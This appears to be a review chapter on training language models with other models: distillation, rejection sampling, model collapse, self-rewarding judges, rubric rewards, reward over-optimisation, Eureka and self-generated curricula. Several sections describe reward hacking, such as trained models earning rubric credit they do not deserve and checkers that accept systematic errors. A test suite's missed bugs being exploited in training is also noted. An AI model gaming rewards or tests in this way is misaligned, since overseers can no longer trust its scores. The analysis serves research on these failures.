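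Developers often have only the teacher's text. The loss is then −log *p*(*v*), where *v* is the token the teacher wrote, such as "sofa". The average of this loss over many samples from the teacher equals the full loss, but the target needs more examples to learn the same probabilities. Sampled text lets developers use a teacher that has a different vocabulary or whose probabilities they can't see.

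DeepSeek used sampled text to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the Qwen versions trained on about 800,000 examples. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model directly by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores for the two versions:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
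|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |

Distillation's advantage is sometimes smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, in which a 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a later reinforcement-learning recipe averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, higher than the 91.4% of the version distilled from R1. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning on questions that were probably too easy, averaged 85.1%. Because the two higher scores are close to the maximum, these tests are a weaker guide to performance on hard problems than the AIME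 is.

A distilled target may learn how to work through problems more than it learns specific answers. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K to be correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the target's AIME score. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that distillation on a small number of examples could beat reinforcement learning from the same starting model. After distillation, the model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress.

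Yang concludes that the ability to reason was already present after pretraining and that 1,000 examples merely brought it out. That plausibly explains much of the gain. But the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 50.0% for the one trained on s1K, so a model of this size can learn more than it did from 1,000 examples. The difference may be due to more examples, a better teacher or both.

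Distillation also needs a teacher that already has the ability. DeepSeek says further progress may require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning. A student can sometimes outperform its teacher, but in the R1 comparison the smaller model was catching up to its teacher.

### Keeping what a checker accepts

A model can also learn from its own attempts if something can tell which of them succeeded. In *rejection sampling*, it generates several answers, a checker discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. *STaR* (2022) applied this to reasoning in four steps:

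1. A model sees a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each of many problems.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The model trains on both sets of reasoning, and the process repeats.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the training loss as the average of

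−log *p*(*r*, *y* | *x*)

over the accepted examples, where *x* is the problem, *r* the reasoning and *y* the answer. This is the same loss as in distillation from sampled text, except that the model has written its own lessons and the checker has chosen among them. The method depends on answers being easier to check than to produce.

This method also depends on the model succeeding occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 50 attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one correct solution to train on. If it never solves the problem, more attempts won't help. STaR's third step partly gets around this by supplying the answer, but the model still has to write sensible reasoning that leads to it. GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way, even at arithmetic.

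Checking only the final answer can also leave bad reasoning in the training data. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and the program will keep the reasoning that came before each correct guess. *STaR* describes this as an open problem. Rejection sampling nevertheless became a standard tool, and DeepSeek used it in one stage of training R1.

### Judging study material by its effect

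Checking that an answer is right doesn't show whether training on it will help. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, which measures the effect of training directly. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains study material based on the passage and sometimes settings for the training run. A copy of the model trains on this material and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The copy's score is the reward for the self-edit, so the original model learns to write more self-edits like those that scored well.

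After this training, the model's study material raised its accuracy on questions about unseen passages from 33.5% to 47.0%. The material also worked better than text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a far more capable model. This is strong evidence that a designer can learn what suits a particular target, though here designer and target were the same model. However, judging each piece of study material requires a separate training run.

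SEAL's self-edits are also limited to training data and settings, which it produces from a fixed template. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model, including its tools or the code around it.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) applies a similar idea to pretraining. The target trains on a limited set of documents until its loss stops falling. The researchers then update the generator, rewarding it for text that is well written, faithful to the source documents and useful for what the target has yet to learn. The generator writes new material, and the target resumes training. This is closer to teaching because the generator's output changes as the target learns.

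### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Model collapse is the decline in variety and accuracy that can occur when each generation of models trains on text from the previous one. The simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian, which is defined by its mean, *μ*, and its variance, *σ*², the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation draws *n* numbers from the previous curve, fits a new curve to them, and discards them.

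Let *m* be the average of the first *n* numbers. For any set of numbers *x*,

Σ(*x* − *μ*)² = Σ(*x* − *m*)² + *n*(*m* − *μ*)²

The left side is *nσ*² on average. The last term is *σ*² on average, because the mean of *n* independent numbers has variance *σ*²/*n*. This leaves (*n* − 1)*σ*² for the middle term. The fitted variance is the middle term divided by *n*, so

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*)*σ*²

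The fitted curve is slightly too narrow because its centre is closer to the sample than the true centre is. Each round loses variance in the same way, so after *t* rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* of the original. With *n* = 100, about 37% remains on average after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more of their variance raise this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

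In a language model, the curve's edges correspond to rare material such as unusual words, obscure facts and uncommon styles. If a model fails to produce a rare fact in one round, that fact will be missing from its successor's training data.

Keeping the original data changes the result dramatically. Suppose that each round adds *n* new numbers to a growing pool and fits the curve to everything in it. In round *t*, the new numbers are only 1/*t* of the pool, and the expected variance is multiplied by

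1 − 1/(*nt*²)

With *n* = 100, the first round removes 1% of the variance and the tenth removes 0.01%. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so more than 98% of the variance remains however long the process runs. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies this effect in a broader range of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows that keeping all the data also prevents collapse in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship.

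Larger samples also help, since each round then adds less random error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that if the sample doubles every round, the expected squared error in the mean never exceeds twice the error from the real data alone. This requires an exponentially growing amount of synthetic data. Another remedy is to keep collecting real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight the new real data must have to prevent collapse.

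A verifier adds information that the model's own samples lack. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model, trained on those answers, matches that rate and the verifier filters its answers in the same way, the figure rises to 93%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Without a verifier, the rate would drift at random around 60%. A verifier that favours some kind of wrong answer would spread that error.

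Checking new data for correctness does not ensure that it stays varied. A checker that rejects correct answers because they look unusual would reduce variety even faster than using no checker. A careful designer would therefore keep the original data as well as filter the new data.

Evidence from realistic pretraining is limited to single rounds, so it cannot show what would happen after ten generations. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased web text, but textbook-style data led to some of the losses that the theory predicts. A plausible explanation is that rephrased pages stay closer to human originals than textbooks written from keywords do.

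### What people still choose

People still make important choices in even the most automated of these methods. They choose the subject, often indirectly through the seeds. Niklaus and colleagues selected the web pages and devised the four formats, and the format affected the results more than the generator's size did. SEAL generated its own training data, but people supplied the passages and the questions that determined its reward.

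People also decide what the filter should reject. For s1K, they favoured difficult questions from many fields and tolerated wrong solutions. A filter can miss things its designers didn't think to check for, including traits that pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

How much synthetic text to add depends on what people want from the target model. In Yang's smaller experiments, loss kept falling as the amount of synthetic text rose to 100 billion tokens, the most he tried, but most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion. A designer model told to minimise loss would have kept adding text after most of those scores had started to fall.

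## Rewards designed or given by another model

A designer model can use a reward to teach a target model tasks that the designer can't demonstrate, because the target learns from its own answers. The designer can score each output itself, acting as a *reward model*, or write a program that does the scoring. A reward model can score essays and medical advice, but it has to run again for every output. A scoring program can run millions of times with little compute and people can read it, but it measures only what the designer can express in code.

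### Feedback from a model in place of people

To train early chatbots, developers had people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and its scores served as the rewards in training. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic gave part of this work to a language model, in a method called Constitutional AI. The language model chose which of two answers better fit a written principle, such as avoiding harm, and the reward model learned from its choices. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness.

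In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers during training. They first trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of marking answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and marked each one out of five. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. The improved model then repeated the process.

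The model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4% over three versions. The scores it gave also agreed more closely with human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped it use knowledge it already had.

Later researchers tried to improve the judging. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also assesses its own judgements and trains on the results. Without this, the model's answers improve but its judging does not, which limits the feedback and encourages reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure). In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges each step of its mathematical reasoning.

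### Judges that reason, and rubrics

Many reward models produce only a number, but newer ones write an assessment first. The reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) writes a critique, and a program extracts the score from it. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the model first writes the principles it will judge by. Its critiques of the same answer vary, so developers can sample several and combine the scores, whereas a model that outputs only a number would return the same one each time. Another model, the Reward Reasoning Model, compares two answers on criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness. Its training rewards it for agreeing with human judgements, so people still set the standard but no longer mark each answer.

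A *rubric* makes the standard explicit by listing criteria for a good answer. If all the criteria describe things the answer should do, the reward is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

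Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Constitutional AI, which used the same set of principles for every task. Developers can now automatically generate a separate rubric for each prompt from reference answers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also adapts the rubric to the pair of answers being compared, following a general "meta-rubric".

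### Why judging can teach

A judge can be useful even if it is no better than the target at producing answers, because judging is often easier. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed Sudoku, including people who couldn't have solved it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers from a model *f*. A checker *g* gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a weight *w*, which in simple filtering is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. The reweighted answers follow the distribution

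*f*_*g*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) *w*(*x*, *y*)

and the *generation–verification gap* is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*_*g*) − *J*(*f*)

This is the improvement from filtering alone, before any training.

Suppose a solver is right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones pass. About 68% of the 140 kept answers are therefore right, up from 10%. If the solver learns to match the kept answers and the checker performs as before, a second round raises the share of right answers to about 98%.

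That second step assumes that the checker's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that 45 of the 1,000 answers have a dropped minus sign, and that the checker accepts all of these and rejects every other wrong answer. It still accepts 5% of wrong answers, so the first kept set is still 68% right. But every wrong answer in it now has a flaw that the checker misses. From then on, each round removes 5% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones:

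| Checker's mistakes | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% right | 68% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Always accepts dropped minus signs | 10% right | 68% | 67% | 49% |

Reinforcement learning could do more damage, because a right answer earns an average reward of 0.95 while an answer with a dropped minus sign earns 1. A model that earned the highest possible reward would therefore always give wrong answers.

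Models used as judges make systematic errors. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can favour models similar to themselves. When Song and colleagues asked models to mark their own answers out of ten, the most common mark was ten.

Song and colleagues also found that the size of the gap depends on the task and the model. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point, probably because checking a fact requires knowing it. On 4-by-4 Sudokus, a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, since they could not check the grids reliably either. In mathematics, with suitable checking methods, models pretrained with more compute had a larger gap as a share of the possible improvement.

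Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts also fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones, much as in the second row of the table.

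### Sharpening

When a model judges its own answers, it gets no new information from outside. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how training on those judgments can still help. A language model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to any given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard. *Sharpening* trains the model to put more probability on the answers it already rates most highly, so that it no longer has to search for them each time.

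One version of this training rewards a high self-rating *r* and penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities *p*. The ideal result is

*p*_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*y* | *x*)/*β*)

where a smaller *β* means stronger sharpening. If the self-rating is simply log *p*, the right-hand side becomes *p* raised to the power 1 + 1/*β*. With *β* = 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gave three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would then give them 78%, 20% and 2%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a repeated version that uses each new model's own probabilities as the next reward. In this example, a second round would raise the favourite to 94%.

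This helps only if the favourite answer is correct. If the second answer is correct instead, accuracy falls from 30% to 20% in the first round. Huang and colleagues found that correct answers to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities, and that choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the standard method of picking the most probable token at each step. Majority voting, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats as a kind of verifier, relies on a similar tendency.

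Sharpening is a form of elicitation. Its filtering version, like rejection sampling, works only if the original model gives good answers a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement, but the reward still comes from the original model's ratings.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard against it eventually makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this *over-optimisation* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to define true quality. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the gold score.

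They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one and grows as they move apart. With *d* as its square root, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

when they picked the proxy's favourite out of *n* answers, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

under reinforcement learning. Here *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method, and this *β* is unrelated to the one in sharpening. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at *d* = *α*/*β*. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

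Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalising the target for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

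√min(log *M*, *K*)

This relationship comes from a simplified model of choosing among random options, and it closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Extra comparisons soon bring little benefit. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who began with 1,000 would need about a trillion.

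Rubrics don't remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit. In medicine, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

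The errors were systematic. Both judges gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges.

Using a better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics themselves. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they rated the target trained with the better judge above the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they rated the original higher on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, probably because listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting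 only once and used a panel of models rather than people, but the pattern appeared in all four main runs.

They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the target's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A designer model could use this sign to decide when to stop training.

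### Writing the reward as a program

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward programs for simulated robots. The search worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and wrote 16 reward programs.
2. For each program that ran, a robot controller trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much of that reward as possible.
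3. A separate test, which people had supplied, measured how well each controller did the task.
4. GPT-4 received the best program, its test score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training. It then wrote 16 revised programs.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for a total of 400 programs. In one example, GPT-4 first rewarded turning an object to the right angle and keeping the fingertips close to it. It later changed the distance formula and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

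On 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's best programs matched or beat rewards written by human experts on 24 (83%), and the average normalised improvement was 52%. Ma and colleagues used training settings tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the human rewards came with the benchmarks, so the comparison does not show what experts could have achieved with 400 attempts and the same feedback. When Eureka received only the test scores as feedback, without the detailed record, its average score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers checked this.

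Many of the successful reward programs had little in common with the human ones, and a few rewarded nearly the opposite yet worked much better. With a Eureka reward and two-stage training, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen repeatedly. GPT-4 never demonstrated the movement, so the target learned the skill by practicing.

People still wrote the test that defined success. For one task, making a humanoid run, the researchers replaced the test with a person's written comments. Most of the 20 people who watched the results preferred the new gait to the earlier one, although it was slower.

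The full loop would take a lot of compute for language models because every candidate reward needs its own training run. If each run took as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, 400 candidates would take about 40 million GPU-hours. Revising the reward during a single run takes less compute. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that do this with rubrics, comparing pairs of answers to find new criteria as the target changes. These methods can catch faults that appear during training, but unlike Eureka, they don't test each revision by its effect on a finished model.

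### Why mathematics and code advanced first

Mathematics and programming have tests similar to Eureka's. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests, and it applies the same standard to every attempt. In The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that how far AI can automate a task depends on how easily someone can verify the result. When nobody can verify it, he thinks developers have to rely on weaker methods, such as imitation, or hope that skills carry over from other tasks.

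Automatic checks also have flaws. A test suite can miss bugs, which an agent can exploit during training, and a model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning. It also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than either alone.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest progress on work without a checkable answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories, and a frozen copy of the same model judged them. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote eight stories, and the judge compared them in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

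When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps, gave it half the weight and divided the rest among the earlier ones. The model trained this way kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while one trained with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred.

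Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. Training also raised the model's win rate against an untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from 12% to 40%, as judged by GPT-5.2. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons but gave them slightly lower marks on a rubric.

The method also improved the model's score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 14.6%. Scoring each answer separately worked almost as well there as comparing pairs, probably because criteria such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects are easier to check than whether a plot is clear. In both fields, the judge was no stronger than the target had been at the start, but people wrote the rubric.

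## Tasks and curricula invented by another model

A target model can learn from a reward only if it sometimes earns that reward. A designer model can therefore help by choosing the tasks and, above all, their difficulty. People usually do this by hand. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) note in *LILO* that developers must continually produce new questions of suitable difficulty for the latest models.

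### Why difficulty matters

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a kind of reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose that a model makes eight independent attempts and succeeds at each with probability *p*. All eight succeed with probability *p*⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the chance of getting any training signal is

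1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is about 8% when the model succeeds 1% of the time, 57% when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 99% when it succeeds half the time. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. Foster and colleagues prove that most existing methods learn nothing from tasks the model never solves or always solves.

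A good curriculum therefore stays at the edge of what the target can do, which moves as the target improves. If training raises the success rate on a set of tasks from 50% to 95%, the chance of a signal falls from 99% to 34%, and the target needs harder tasks.

### Self-play and invented environments

Self-play solves this problem in board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved as it did, so the difficulty rose automatically, and the rules determined who had won. Most other tasks have no opponent, so something else has to make them harder.

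In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used a program that invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the method in three steps. POET keeps a population of courses, each paired with a walker, and periodically makes altered copies of courses whose walkers have reached a minimum score. It trains each walker on its own course. It also tests every walker on every course, and if a walker from another course does better than the course's own walker, a copy of the better one replaces it.

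Direct training and a curriculum leading straight to the target course both failed on many of the courses that POET's walkers mastered. This suggests that some skills are easiest to learn by first training on tasks that seem unrelated. But the setting was narrow, and the follow-up *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that nobody had a general way to measure whether such a process was still making progress.

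POET alters its courses at random. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), researchers instead trained the designer, using a method called PAIRED. A designer rewarded only for making a learner fail would build impossible environments. PAIRED avoids this with two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards the designer for

regret ≈ *U*(antagonist) − *U*(protagonist)

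where *U* is a learner's payoff in the same environment. Suppose that escaping from a maze pays 1. If the maze has no exit, both learners get 0 and the regret is 0. If the exit is next to the start, both get 1 and the regret is again 0. The designer earns a reward only when the antagonist escapes and the protagonist doesn't, which shows that the maze is solvable and that the protagonist has something to learn. However, the antagonist is only a stand-in for the best possible player, so a solvable maze that defeats both learners looks the same as an impossible one.

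Regret also avoids a flaw in scoring tasks by success rate. A model asked to guess coin tosses will succeed half the time, so the formula above would give the task an ideal score even though there is nothing to learn. The expected regret would be zero, because two learners would do equally well on average.

Many learnable tasks are still pointless. *OMNI* (2023) used a model trained on human text to judge which learnable tasks were also interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was learning. In its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the environments as code. A designer that writes code can invent kinds of task that nobody listed beforehand, whereas PAIRED's designer could only adjust settings that people had defined. The language model's judgments of what is interesting still come from people, so it might overlook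 tasks that people find dull but that would help the target.

### One model sets and solves the exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model invent programming exercises and learn from solving them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that fits several examples. For the first two types, the process works as follows:

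1. The model sees some of its earlier exercises and writes a different program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, give two different outputs or use certain risky packages. The output of an accepted program becomes part of the exercise.
3. The model attempts the exercise several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. Each correct solution earns a reward of 1. The proposal earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded, but it earns nothing if they all failed.
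5. Training updates the model on both its proposals and its solutions.

To set an exercise of the third type, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a short description. When solving it, the model sees only half the examples and must write a program that also fits the other half, so it can't just list the answers.

Zhao and colleagues say that the proposal reward favours moderate difficulty. In fact, it favours fairly hard exercises. With eight attempts, the expected reward for an exercise that the model solves with probability *p* is

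(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

where the second term removes the reward for exercises that the model fails every time. This peaks when the model succeeds about 26% of the time. The mismatch is fairly harmless, since 90% of groups of eight attempts would still give a training signal at that level.

The researchers supplied one example program, which returned its input. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on mathematics and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every exercise was about code. Larger models gained more, with the 3-billion-parameter version improving by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 13.2. On tests that resembled the exercises, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

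The main comparison is less convincing. The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than the best rival trained on tasks people had selected, but the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5. When Zhao and colleagues used the same version as that rival, Absolute Zero averaged about 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the rival, which was trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, and 46.3 for another model trained on 8,500. The invented exercises were therefore about as good as human ones, which is still impressive for a method that starts with almost no examples.

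### A challenger and a solver

Python can't check most questions written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a majority vote instead. They made two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, and trained them in turn:

1. The challenger writes mathematics questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct.
2. The challenger earns 1 − 2|*a* − ½|, where *a* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them match. Questions worded like others in the same batch earn less.
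3. After this training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
4. The solver trains on these questions, using its own most common answers as labels, and the next round begins.

Huang and colleagues chose 50% because, for a solver with success rate *p*, the KL divergence between its present behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least

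*p*(1 − *p*)/2*β*²

where *β* is a constant of the training method. This is largest at *p* = ½. It is only a lower bound, though, so a question at 50% need not teach the most. Also, *a* measures whether the solver agrees with itself, which is different from whether it is right.

Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 48.6 to 53.7. When an untrained copy wrote the questions, the smaller model still reached 45.0 and the larger one 52.1, so training the challenger added 4.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, but Huang and colleagues report the smaller model's gain as 7.5 points in their summary and 4.8 in their table.

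The fourth round made the 4-billion-parameter model worse. Huang and colleagues also tried using one shared model for both roles, and it peaked after a single round:

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

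These label accuracies measure how often the labels matched answers from Google's Gemini. In a separate check against GPT-4o, accuracy fell similarly over the first three rounds, from 79% to 69% to 63%. The design makes some decline likely, because the challenger gets the highest reward for questions the solver answers inconsistently, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

But wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduced variety or strengthened the model's existing biases.

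### Rewarding the student's progress

Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward the designer for questions of the right difficulty, whether or not those questions help the target. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAR, a system that directly measures how much the questions help, much as SEAL did for study material.

The researchers began with competition problems that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed to solve in all 128 attempts. Of these, 719 came from a collection called MATH, and the researchers used half for training and half for testing. One copy of the model, the teacher, then wrote four sets of 64 questions with answers, without seeing the hard problems. For each set, four student copies trained for ten steps and then tried a sample of the hard training problems. The teacher's reward for a set was the average rise in the students' accuracy.

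After each cycle, the students went back to their starting weights. But if the teacher's average reward over three cycles exceeded one percentage point, a student trained on the best set of questions became the new starting point. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion, and saw at most four in runs of up to 200 cycles. After a promotion, the teacher had to write questions that would help the better student.

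To test the questions themselves, the researchers trained fresh students on them and then on the hard problems. They measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct, on the hard test problems from MATH:

| Training | Pass@32 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.3 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 2.6 |
| Hard problems, four times as many attempts | 12.4% | 7.4 |
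| Plus questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 7.5 |
| Plus questions from SOAR | 18.9% | 5.3 |
| Plus 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8% | 0.9 |

SOAR's questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a set of problems that played no part in the teacher's training. On MATH, SOAR led to some progress on hard problems from which the model had been learning almost nothing, but students still solved only 1.7% of them with one attempt each, up from 0.5%.

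Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged only 33% of the SOAR teacher's questions to have correct answers, compared with 55% for the teacher rewarded for difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues think variety and clear wording mattered more than correct answers. By one measure, a sample of 128 SOAR questions covered the equivalent of 28 distinct concepts, while the other teacher's covered only 11. One of the three teachers rewarded for difficulty produced questions that led to little or no progress.

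SOAR's teachers did not get better at solving the hard problems, so writing useful exercises seems to be a partly separate skill. This is encouraging for using a designer model to train a target at least as capable as itself. The teachers also had some of this skill before training, since an untrained copy sometimes wrote questions that worked well. Training made them write good questions more reliably. These results don't settle whether the students gained new abilities.

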